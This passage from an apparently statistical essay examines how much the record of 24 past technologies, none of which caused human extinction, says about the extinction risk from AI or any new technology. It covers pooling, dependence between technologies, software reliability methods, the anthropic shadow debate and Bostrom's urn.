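He considers the last two classes the least informative. For AI, he had at most a few dozen incidents in which systems killed people. He had to extrapolate from these to eight billion deaths, and none of the curves he used passed a test of fit. The figure for species also depends on a judgment about how fast AI would act. He gave half the weight to the pace of a biological species, which implies almost no extinctions within 50 years, and half to a pace set by the amount of computation.

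Combining the classes gives about 4% with an ordinary weighted average and 0.03% with a geometric one, which in effect averages orders of magnitude. The ordinary average is the better choice here because the classes are more like rival ideas about what AI resembles than noisy measurements of the same quantity. A geometric average would make sense for the latter. If there is a one-in-three chance that AI resembles a class with a 6% risk, that possibility alone contributes 2%, however safe AI would be if it resembled something else. Most of the estimated risk therefore comes from uncertainty about which class AI belongs to.

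He concludes that existential risks in the single digits or low double digits are consistent with history.

### Partial pooling

According to Freitas-Groff, 62% to 80% of very large animal species died out in the Americas and Australia after humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Eurasia and Africa. A single average across all species would hide this difference, but estimating each continent's rate only from its own species would waste information when a continent had few of them.

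Cancer researchers also have to decide whether to pool groups in "basket trials", which test one drug on patients who have different tumours with the same mutation. One such trial had ten groups of 4 to 26 patients. According to *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility*, if the groups respond differently, pooling them gives a result that mainly reflects the tumour types with the most patients. Analysing each group separately leaves some groups with hardly any evidence.

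Partial pooling estimates each group's rate partly from its own record and partly from the records of the other groups. A hierarchical model does this by assuming that each group's rate is drawn from a common distribution, whose average and spread the analyst also has to estimate. *Income, education, and other poverty-related variables* (2023) explains that the model treats all groups as one when the spread is near zero and treats them separately when it is very large. Estimates for small groups depend more on the other groups' records than estimates for large groups do. In *A Flat Connection*, Bindoff (2026) computes a "prior fraction" for each group, which is the share of the information about that group that comes from the common distribution instead of the group's own data.

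Pooling is attractive because the data can supply the prior, so the analyst doesn't have to invent one (Gelman 2006, *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*). A standard teaching example, used at Carnegie Mellon University, has 71 experiments on tumours in laboratory rats. The first 70 show how much tumour rates vary between experiments, and that variation becomes the prior for the last one.

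### One trial per technology

Technologies surely differ in how dangerous they are, and this approach is designed for such differences. But it is less informative here than in the rat experiments, because each experiment had many rats and each technology supplies only one trial.

Suppose each technology has its own risk of causing extinction, drawn independently from a distribution with mean m. Averaged over this distribution, the probability that a technology causes no extinction is 1 − m, so the probability that 24 technologies cause none is (1 − m)^24. This depends only on m, so we can't infer how much the risk varies between technologies from a record with no extinctions.

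*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) proves a general version of this with coins. If someone flips many coins once each and half land heads, the coins could all be fair, or half could always land heads and half always tails. A second flip of each coin would distinguish these cases. If all four possible results come up equally often, almost every coin must be close to fair, whereas if each coin always landed the same way, every pair would match. In general, t flips per coin reveal only the first t moments of the distribution of the coins' probabilities of heads, and the first moment is the average.

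Every technology might have a 2% chance of causing extinction, or 96% of technologies might have no chance and 4% a 50% chance. The average risk is 2% in both worlds, and in both there is a 62% chance that 24 technologies cause no extinction, so we can't tell from history which world we live in. This doesn't matter for a technology we know nothing about, because the estimate is 2% either way. It matters a great deal if we have good evidence that AI is one of the dangerous few, because its risk would be 2% in the first world and 50% in the second.

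### Five kinds of technology

Similar technologies might share a level of risk. The 24 entries fall fairly naturally into five kinds: materials and living things (seven), transport (six), power (four), information (four), and the organisation of production (three). Grouping them this way gives each kind several trials, and the spread between kinds affects the result.

In the extreme case, either every technology of a given kind would cause extinction or none would. One harmless entry would then imply that all others of its kind were harmless, so the record would amount to five trials, with an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, on the average risk. If the kinds do not differ, there are 24 trials and the bound is 11.7%.

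In the table's two intermediate cases, each kind of technology has its own risk, drawn from a Beta distribution worth ten imagined trials in the "moderately" case and one in the "widely" case. If the average risk were 5%, the standard deviation between kinds would be about 7 percentage points in the first case and 15 in the second. The estimates assume a uniform prior for the average risk.

| How much the kinds differ | 95% bound on the average risk | Estimate for another information technology | Estimate for a technology of a new kind |
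|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 11.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Moderately | 13.9% | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Widely | 24.8% | 1.6% | 8.0% |
| Completely | 45.1% | 0% | 14.3% |

A wider spread moves the last two columns in opposite directions. If kinds differ widely, the harmlessness of writing, printing, computers and the internet is good evidence about a fifth information technology but weak evidence about anything else. An estimate for AI therefore depends on whether AI is another information technology or the first of a new kind, and on how much kinds differ. For a new kind, widening the assumed spread raises the estimate from 3.8% to 14.3%, with the same history and the same prior for the average.

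We can't tell from the data which row is right. *Intuitive joint priors for variance parameters* (2019) reports simulations with only five groups, in which the spread between groups was hard to estimate even when each group had 10 or 50 members. Adding groups helped more than enlarging them. In Gelman's example of eight groups, taken from experiments on coaching for a school admissions test, two priors for the spread that analysts had used as neutral strongly constrained the answer. He also notes that the data in such a model can never rule out a spread of zero. The spread is harder to estimate from five kinds of technology with no extinctions among them than in either of these examples.

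For someone already convinced that the average risk is high, the record favours a wide spread of risk across kinds of technology. If the average is 10%, the chance that 24 technologies cause no extinction is 8% when the kinds don't differ in risk and 59% when they differ completely. A person who refuses to lower the average should therefore conclude that the danger is concentrated in a few kinds. But someone less committed to that average can explain the same record by lowering it, and the record doesn't favour either explanation.

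The discussion above is about how similar the technologies' risks are. Technologies can also be dependent because one runs on another, and this needs a separate correction.

### A sensitivity table

When the prior has this much influence, a single estimate is not enough. Gelman regards any noninformative or weakly informative prior as provisional, to be revised if the result contradicts something the analyst knows. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) suggests finding the prior at which the decision would change and asking an expert whether that prior is plausible.

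Suppose a government would restrict a technology if its estimated extinction risk were above 1%. If someone's initial estimate is 25%, observing 24 technologies that didn't cause extinction lowers it to 1% only if the prior counts for no more than one imagined trial. The prior can count for up to 2.7 trials if the initial estimate is 10%, and up to 24 if it is 2%. The debate can then focus on whether anyone should give a 25% prior so little weight.

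The table below shows how the estimate for the next technology varies. The five-trial column applies to a technology of a new kind if kinds differ completely. Given the prior, the rate has a 95% chance of being below the 95% limit.

| Prior | Starting estimate | Estimate, 24 trials | 95% limit, 24 trials | Estimate, 5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter on "never", quarter on "always" | 50% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
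| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 2.0% | 7.6% | 8.3% |
| Beta(1, 3) | 25% | 3.6% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 3.8% | 11.3% | 14.3% |
| Beta(5, 15) | 25% | 11.4% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Going from 24 trials to five roughly quadruples the estimate under Jeffreys' prior but barely changes it under Beta(1, 99), because most of that estimate comes from the prior. An author who reports 0.8% should disclose that the figure is mostly prior opinion and give the reasons for starting at 1%.

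## Correcting for technologies that depend on one another

Sorting technologies by kind accounts for the possibility that similar ones are similarly dangerous, but technologies also depend on one another more directly. Electricity made the computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible. Bekar and colleagues add that biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics all rely on computers and electricity, and that progress in each affects the others. The list of 24 also comes close to counting the steam engine three times, because steam locomotives and steamships are both built around one.

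All the recent technologies in the record also come from one connected civilisation. A country that inspects its boilers will probably inspect its aircraft too, so a run of technologies without a catastrophe may reflect one fortunate set of institutions rather than many separate pieces of luck.

### Galton's problem

Anthropologists faced the same problem in the 19th century. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Edward Tylor compared the customs of about 350 peoples. He found, for example, that 22 of them both named parents after a child and had husbands live with their wives' families, twice as many as he expected by chance. He took such patterns as evidence of causes at work throughout humanity.

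The statistician Francis Galton, who heard Tylor present the work, objected that peoples might have borrowed their customs from neighbours or inherited them from common ancestors. Galton regarded such cases as duplicate copies of one original (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018, *Parasites and politics*). The 22 matching peoples might then be only a handful of independent cases.

Ignoring dependence between cases can produce badly wrong results. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other but nearby nations had similar values. The usual method found a relationship in up to 77% of the simulations, compared with the 5% expected by chance. They also reanalysed 12 published findings and found that half were compatible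 with no relationship.

Researchers sometimes skip the correction because they don't know exactly how their cases are related. Bromham and colleagues reply that skipping it is itself a radical assumption, because it treats the Netherlands as no more likely to resemble Belgium than Zimbabwe. Treating 24 technologies as independent likewise assumes that the dangers of the railway are no more likely to resemble those of the steam engine than those of writing.

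The correction should depend on which dangers the technologies share, and shared parts are only a rough guide to that. A locomotive's boiler can explode for the same reasons as a factory's. The internet runs on electricity, but the fact that power lines haven't ended humanity is weak evidence about what a computer network might do.

### Effective sample size

Survey researchers have a standard way of measuring how much information dependent cases provide. If n cases fall into clusters of m, and r is the correlation between two cases in the same cluster, the effective sample size is

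n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Every case counts in full when r is zero, and each cluster counts as a single case when r is one. With clusters of five and an r of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 24 technologies count as 8 independent trials. The upper bound on the extinction rate rises from 12% to 31%.

A correlation of 0.5 is high. If the average technology had a 10% chance of causing extinction, learning that one technology in a cluster would cause it would raise the chance for each of the others to 55%. That might be reasonable for the steam engine and the railway, but it seems too high for electricity and biotechnology.

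The formula is an approximation here because it measures the precision of an average, whereas the upper bound depends on the probability of seeing no events. That probability can vary even when r stays the same. Suppose each cluster has its own risk, drawn from a Beta distribution that gives an r of 0.5. The exact bound for clusters of five is then 25%. If each cluster instead has a 50% chance that all its members share one outcome, and the members are otherwise independent, the bound is 22%. Other kinds of dependence with the same r can raise the bound to about 33%, so the formula's 31% is near the worst case but can be slightly too low.

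Like the spread between kinds of technology, r can't be inferred from a record without extinctions. An author has to argue for a value from what is known about the dangers, and should report the result for several values.

### Two ways of grouping the list

One defensible grouping follows descent and produces nine clusters:

- plants and animals
- smelting, bronze and iron
- the wheel and the water wheel
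- writing and printing
- the three-masted sailing ship
- the steam engine, the railway and the iron steamship
- the factory system, mass production and lean production
- the internal combustion engine, the motor vehicle and the airplane
- electricity, the computer, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology

The other follows era, on the view that technologies of the same period share scientific knowledge, governments and rivalries between states. It produces five clusters:

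- plants, animals and smelting
- the wheel, writing, bronze and iron
- the water wheel, the three-masted ship and printing
- the six entries from the steam engine to electricity
- the eight from the 20th century or later

The clusters differ in size, so the table applies the formula to each one and adds up the results.

| Grouping | r | Effective trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 11.7% |
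| Descent | 0.2 | 17.3 | 15.9% |
| Descent | 0.5 | 12.7 | 21.1% |
| Descent | 1 | 9 | 28.3% |
| Era | 0.2 | 13.1 | 20.4% |
| Era | 0.5 | 8.1 | 30.9% |
| Era | 1 | 5 | 45.1% |

The choice of r matters about as much as the choice of grouping. Grouping by descent is better if the danger comes from how a technology works, and grouping by era is better if it comes from what governments and companies do with the technology. Laplace's rule also gives higher estimates with fewer trials. At an r of 0.5, its estimate rises from 3.8% to 6.8% with clusters by descent and to 9.9% with clusters by era.

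Grouping only partly solves the problem, because it treats the clusters as independent of each other and all members of a cluster as equally related. Bromham and colleagues point out that Maori and Marquesan culture resemble each other more than either resembles Balinese culture, although a standard sample puts all three in one region. In simulations by Claessens and colleagues, the rate of false findings stayed above 50% in the worst cases even after controlling for language family. Among the technologies, the computer and the internet are closer to each other than to biotechnology. Steam turbines drive most electric generators, although grouping by descent puts steam and electricity in different clusters.

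A weak correlation across the whole list can matter more than a strong one within small clusters. If every pair of technologies had a correlation of 0.1 because of shared institutions, the 24 technologies would count as 7.3 trials, and the upper bound would be 34%. Making the list longer would help very little, because the effective sample size approaches 1/r as n grows. At this correlation, even thousands of technologies would count as fewer than ten trials.

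### Faster spread and better safety engineering

The trials also differ because the world has changed. Farming took some 5,000 years to spread from the Near East to Britain, while the internet reached most of humanity within a few decades. The world now has about 17 times as many people as in 1500, and their economies depend on one another for food, fuel and medicine. A danger that arises only when a technology reaches nearly everyone had little chance to appear in the Bronze Age.

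One response is to give older technologies less weight. Ten of the 24 came before the steam engine. If each of the ten counts as half a trial, the total is 19 and the upper bound is 14.6%. If they are excluded, 14 trials remain and the bound is 19.3%. The bound rises much more when this is combined with the correction for dependence. At an r of 0.5, the 14 later technologies count as about 6 trials when grouped by descent (a bound of 38%) and 3.5 when grouped by era (a bound of 58%).

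Slow spread also gave people time to find problems while few were exposed to them. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose doing this deliberately, by expanding use of a new type of system only as evidence of safe operation accumulates. Many old technologies went through something similar by accident, but a technology that can reach a billion people in a few years will do so only if its makers or governments hold it back.

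Safety engineering works in the other direction, because people apply its methods to one technology after another. After a series of boiler explosions, American engineers drew up a code for building boilers in 1914, and in the 1960s they extended it to nuclear reactor vessels. Crash investigation, licensing and product testing have also spread well beyond the industries that first needed them. If these practices reduce the risk of extinction as well as of ordinary accidents, the record of older technologies overstates the danger of newer ones.

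This inheritance also creates dependence. If the same institutions kept 14 technologies safe, the record is evidence about those institutions and could mislead us about a technology they can't control. Outcomes can also be negatively correlated, when harm from one technology leads people to make the next one safer. In principle, negative correlation makes each trial more informative, which would lower the bound.

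### What failure-free software can prove

Engineers who approve safety-critical software also face dependence and changing conditions, and they have worked out what a record without failures can establish. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered the requirement that some aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. If an assessor knows only that a program has run for some time without failure, their formula matches Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant version of Laplace's rule and gives the program an even chance of running as long again without failure. Before assigning an even chance to a billion hours without failure, the assessor would have to test the program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without seeing it fail.

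Assessors can also appeal to the success of earlier products made by the same method, an argument close to the one from past technologies. Littlewood and Strigini apply Laplace's rule, which gives the next product a 96% chance of success after 24 successes in a row. They call such results "rather disappointing" and think even these figures are probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in an important way. Nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The same problem is more severe for someone who adds AI to a list of technologies that begins with farming.

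Engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program as backups for one another, hoping that the versions will fail at different times. Experiments found that this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Similarly, technologies with no common ancestry could all become dangerous in the same circumstances, such as a world war.

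### Doubts about independence

Assessors are rarely certain whether tests are independent. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them account for such doubts. They state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that a program meets its target, then find the least favourable result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) uses this method to find the lowest justified probability that software will keep running without failure.

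*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applied the method to a nuclear plant's protection system with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. The model has one parameter for how often the software fails and another for how likely one failure is to follow another. If the tests are completely dependent, any number of them counts as one. Salako and Zhao gave a 5% probability to positive dependence between tests. As failure-free tests accumulated, the assessor's worst-case confidence in the software rose to a peak and then fell towards zero.

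Suppose someone thinks the extinction rate per technology is either 1% or 20%, with equal probability, and is certain that the trials are independent. After 24 technologies without an extinction, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 0.6%. If the same person starts with a 5% suspicion that all technologies share one outcome, it falls only to 5.3%. After 300 technologies without an extinction, it would rise back to 29%. Independent trials would be unlikely to produce a record that long even at a rate of 1%, so the record would suggest that the trials were never independent, in which case it is weak evidence about the rate.

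This reversal depends on ruling out a rate of zero. Someone who gives zero a substantial probability can attribute a very long record without a catastrophe to a rate of zero, and Salako and Zhao report similar preliminary results for software that may contain no faults. Negative dependence made no visible difference to their results when the software never failed, so learning from past harm may do little to lower the bound in practice. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also from 2022, they found that assuming independence sometimes supports cautious claims rather than optimistic ones, and that a record with no failures can justify less confidence than one with a few.

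### When conditions change

Engineers also disagree about how much a good record is worth after a system or its surroundings change. Under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, so no earlier technology would count as evidence about AI. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, accept that small changes occasionally ruin reliability but think that old evidence usually keeps some of its value. They ask how much it helps to believe that the change was an improvement.

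In one of their examples, a company has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants to use it in another. It wants 95% confidence that the car will cause no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles. If it had no record from elsewhere but was already 90% confident that the car met a much stricter design goal, it would need about 75 million miles without a fatality. If the company has strong grounds for thinking that the second city is no more dangerous than the first, a good record in the first can reduce the driving needed in the second, sometimes to nothing. With weaker grounds, such as 80% confidence, the exact strength of the belief makes no difference.

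Beyond a certain point, additional safe driving in the first city increases the amount needed in the second. The company's stated beliefs don't rule out that a car that is extremely safe in one city is dangerous in the other, and the worst-case calculation gives that possibility more and more weight. To avoid this, the company needs evidence that links the car's safety in the two cities. An argument that AI will be safe because people have become better at managing technology needs a similar link, such as evidence that the methods that made aircraft safe also work on AI systems.

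Evidence of that sort is scarce even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found little hard evidence on how far recommended engineering practices improve the chances of success. Meanwhile, a proposed British reactor needed a protection system that would fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for a plant approved two decades earlier. Regulators can also wrongly approve a system. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

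### Which way each correction moves the result

| Correction | Upper bound from the record | Estimate for a new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Positive dependence | Rises | Rises for a technology unlike the others, but may fall for a close relative |
| Less weight for older technologies | Rises | Usually rises |
| Faster spread and wider reach | Rises when applied to new technologies | Usually rises |
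| Safety methods that carry over | Falls only if there is evidence that they work on the new technology | Falls if they work, but may rise if people rely on them wrongly |

The corrections for dependence and age reduce the amount of evidence, so they raise the upper bound without showing that technology is more dangerous than it seemed. Changes in how widely technologies spread and how safely they are engineered affect the risk itself. If wider spread doubles the risk of a new technology and better engineering halves it, the two cancel out. If better engineering cuts the doubled risk by only a tenth, the risk is still 80% higher than before. The record of 24 technologies can't show how large either effect is, so adjusting for either requires other evidence.

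## Allowing for the fact that only survivors can count

If a technology had caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who counts will therefore find zero extinctions, whether past technologies were safe or people were extremely lucky. A result that was certain in advance usually provides no evidence. If that is true here, the record of zero extinctions cannot support the 12% upper bound or any other estimate based on it.

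Suppose again that the extinction risk per technology is either 1% or 20%, and picture 1,000 planets like Earth under each risk. After 24 technologies, people are still alive on about 786 of the low-risk planets and about 5 of the high-risk ones. Survivors on every one of these planets list the 24 technologies and find that none caused extinction, so they can't tell from the list alone which risk their planet faced.

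If the clean list is no evidence, someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely would still think so, and would estimate the risk from the next technology at 10.5%, halfway between 1% and 20%. If survival is evidence, they would now think the lower risk much more likely, because far more planets survive under it, and their estimate would fall to 1.1%.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, made the case for distrusting the record. In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as a supervolcanic eruption has probability P of happening in some past period, and humans have probability Q of surviving it. We are alive, so either there was no eruption (probability 1 − P) or there was one and humans survived (probability PQ). The probability that living people will find an eruption in their past is therefore

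PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to 1/11, or 9%, and the true probability is 5.5 times as high. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

The "anthropic shadow" is the part of history that observers can't see because it would have prevented their existence. A 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the past million years would have left no geologists to find its crater, so the absence of such a crater doesn't show that these impacts are rare.

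Ćirković and colleagues used the idea against a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had noted that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies than colliders reach for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody would be here to notice if cosmic rays had destroyed them. They prefer a calculation by Max Tegmark and Bostrom that uses the Earth's age. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that the rate in our galaxy is below one in a billion per year.

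Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural hazards, and noted that human-made ones are generally hard to learn about from deep history. But their reasoning also applies to a list of technologies, since extinction is the case in which Q is zero. Alexey Turchin and two anonymous coauthors extended it to human-made climate change. If survivors underestimate how close the climate is to a tipping point, a small human disturbance could push it past that point.

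### Thomas's critique

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the whole idea of allowing for survivorship. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that they could hardly have had different evidence.

He illustrates this with a man who wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. If the man seeks out ten centenarians who follow the diet, he learns almost nothing from the fact that none of them died of a heart attack, because he would have found such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If he instead picks ten young people on the diet at random and all of them live to 100, he has good evidence for the diet, because the way he chose them didn't guarantee that they would survive.

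To decide which case humanity resembles, Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill studies Earth's history and finds no fatal eruption. She could have found one, so she can treat its absence as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything she knows about Earth. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact bears on volcanoes. Jack should therefore draw the same conclusion as Jill.

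Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the figure of 5.5 but not the inference. The formula takes the chance of eruption as known and gives the number of eruptions that survivors should expect to find, whereas real survivors know the number and want to find the chance.

Suppose people have lived through 11 periods with one eruption, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1/2 or 1/11. If Q, the chance of surviving an eruption, is 10%, survivors are about four times as likely to find exactly one eruption when the chance is 1/2, which taken alone favours the higher rate. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as probable when the chance is 1/11. Together, the two facts give odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of 1/11, the rate in the record. A coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses would give the same odds between these two chances of heads, because Q cancels out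 of the calculation.

Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect, as when someone looks at a medical test result and forgets how common the disease is. Applied to the list of 24, his argument makes survival strong evidence, favouring the 1% risk over the 20% risk by 166 to 1.

### Assumptions about self-locating evidence

Philosophers call facts about who, where or when one is "self-locating evidence". The two sides disagree partly because there is no accepted rule for using it.

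Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, defends a version of the rule that people should usually match their confidence to the known chances. Under this rule, a person who knows that a coin is fair should be 50% confident of heads, even if heads would lead to many more people being born. Thomas expects relying on it to be controversial, because it can conflict with other rules when an event, such as extinction, changes how many people ever live.

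Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for worlds with more observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of actual observers, so the answer depends on which group you choose. The table applies these rules to the risks of 1% and 20%, starting from even odds. It assumes there are enough planets for some to survive under either risk, that equal numbers of people live in each period between technologies, and that the risk stays the same in the future.

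| Rule | Odds for the 1% risk | Probability of the 20% risk | Estimated risk from the next technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's principle, or self-indication | 166 to 1 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-sampling from everyone who has lived so far | 37 to 1 | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Self-sampling from everyone who will ever live | 8 to 1 | 11% | 3.0% |
| Self-sampling from survivors of 24 technologies only | 1 to 1 | 50% | 10.5% |

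Only the last row gives the full anthropic shadow. It excludes everyone whose planet died before its 24th technology, although those people could count technologies as well as we can. It also requires so many planets that some survive however high the risk is. Both assumptions are strong, and the first has no obvious justification apart from the result it produces.

The third row shows the effect of the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect, because a long future would make us unusually early members of our species. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier essay, recommends treating the shadow with similar suspicion and finds no shadow under self-indication. It also describes a planet where catastrophes never kill everyone but sometimes turn the blue sky permanently green. People under a blue sky face the same statistical problem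 as survivors, and it would be odd for them to ignore its colour when estimating how often catastrophes happen.

More recent work has not produced an agreed rule. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes treating as evidence both that a particular observer exists and that this observer's data were the ones analysed. In its main example, the abundance of life around small stars, the result agrees with self-sampling. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) is closer to Thomas. It accepts that nobody could observe a lifeless world, but argues that this doesn't explain why life exists.

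On balance, Thomas has the better argument, and a compiler can use the record in the ordinary way. Someone who gives the full shadow a 10% chance of being right can weight the two results accordingly, which raises the estimate in this example from 1.1% to 2.1%.

### Disasters that leave witnesses

The dispute matters much less for disasters that leave many people alive. In Ćirković and colleagues' model, the true rate is at most 1/Q times the rate survivors observe. If a disaster kills a tenth of humanity, and Q is set at 0.9 because nine-tenths of the possible observers remain, the true rate is at most 11% higher than the observed rate. Counts of wars and epidemics therefore need little adjustment, and counts of nuclear near misses need none.

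The record of disasters that left survivors can also help to check the inference about extinction. Suppose each technology is as likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity and leave survivors as it is to kill everyone. If both risks were 20%, a technology that did not cause extinction would have a 25% chance of having caused the lesser disaster, and the chance that 24 such technologies caused none would be only 0.1%. If both risks were 1%, that chance would be 78%. Even someone who thinks our survival is no evidence about extinction risk should then favour the lower figure, because survivors could have seen the lesser disasters. Counting the epidemics in the Americas as one such disaster changes little, since the chance of at most one would still be below 1% if both risks were 20%.

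The check depends on the assumed link between lesser disasters and extinction. If lesser disasters are a quarter as likely as extinction, the chance of a record without one is 21% at the higher risk and 94% at the lower, so such a record is much weaker evidence. The check doesn't work for hazards that would kill everyone or nobody, such as the collider accidents that Hut and Rees considered.

### Humanity's long survival

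Snyder-Beattie and colleagues faced the same problem when they used humanity's age to set an upper limit on the risk of natural extinction. At their limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, *Homo sapiens* would have had about a 10% chance of surviving this long. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million, so they consider it nearly certain that the rate is lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the 10% limit to 1 in 870,000.

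A species needs time to develop language, writing and science before it can date its own fossils, so any species that can do this may have a long past, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested four models of how long this development takes. If it happens by chance at a constant rate, allowing for this survivorship bias less than doubles their upper limits on the extinction rate, even if the development is expected to take billions of years.

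The bias is so small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that develop science do so early. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science normally takes a million. A species that developed science before dying out would typically have done so in about 1,000 years, so its past would be short. A past of 200,000 years would therefore still be evidence of a low risk.

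The bias becomes severe only if science takes a nearly fixed amount of time to develop. If it always took 200,000 years, every species that developed science would have survived at least that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a nearly fixed time implausible, partly because human development has varied. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

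They also looked at evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and there have been only 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years. The Toba supervolcano erupted about 74,000 years ago, and some researchers think it nearly wiped out humanity. But most other great apes show no population collapse at that time, which makes it less likely that humans survived through extraordinary luck.

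Thomas thinks even their correction is unnecessary. They take as given that humans survived long enough to develop science, but that survival is evidence that the extinction rate is low. When he includes this evidence, he gets the original limits back, even if science takes a fixed time to develop.

Neither version of the calculation gives a limit for new technologies. The limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, and nuclear weapons and AI did not exist for almost all of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the lower of Kennedy's odds would imply an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious limit.

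The limits are still useful for natural risks that technology makes worse. For example, anyone who puts the risk of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year has to explain how modern conditions, such as air travel, made that risk at least 14 times as high as it used to be.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one so far, and he attributes this to luck ("We have just been lucky") rather than to care or wisdom.

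Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb, which requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Nobody knew this before physicists worked it out. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, almost anyone could have destroyed a city. He also describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, in which American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the serious error was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in this one.

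The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it says that if technology keeps developing, civilization will at some point become extremely likely to be devastated unless the world has much stronger policing and global governance. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

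Drawing no black balls is better evidence that the urn holds few of them than that it holds none. Suppose the urn holds 1,000 balls. If 100 are black, the chance of drawing 24 balls and finding no black one is only 8%. If one is black, the chance is 98%, so 24 draws without a black ball are hardly evidence against there being one. But one black ball is enough to make the hypothesis true, and people will draw it if they empty the urn. If every number of black balls from 0 to 1,000 was equally likely before any draws, the chance that the urn contains none is still only 25/1,001, or 2.5%, after 24 draws without a black ball. A different prior would give a very different answer.

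A clean record doesn't show that we were lucky, either, because it would also be likely if 1% of the balls were black. The case for luck has to come from examples such as fission, but these show only that inventors didn't know what they were about to draw, not that the ball was likely to be black.

The fates of single societies provide some evidence free of the anthropic shadow, because outsiders survive to record them. Bostrom finds no civilization destroyed by its own inventions, although he notes that deforestation may have contributed to the collapse of some local populations, including Easter Island's. He adds that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who did not invent them.

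All these calculations assume that people draw at random from a well-mixed urn, which they do not. Bostrom suggests changes to make the metaphor more realistic. The balls could have textures that hint at their colours, so that researchers can avoid some of the dangerous balls. Strings could join some balls, so that drawing one pulls out others. The urn is probably shaped like a tube, since some inventions have to come before others, and many people are reaching into it at once.

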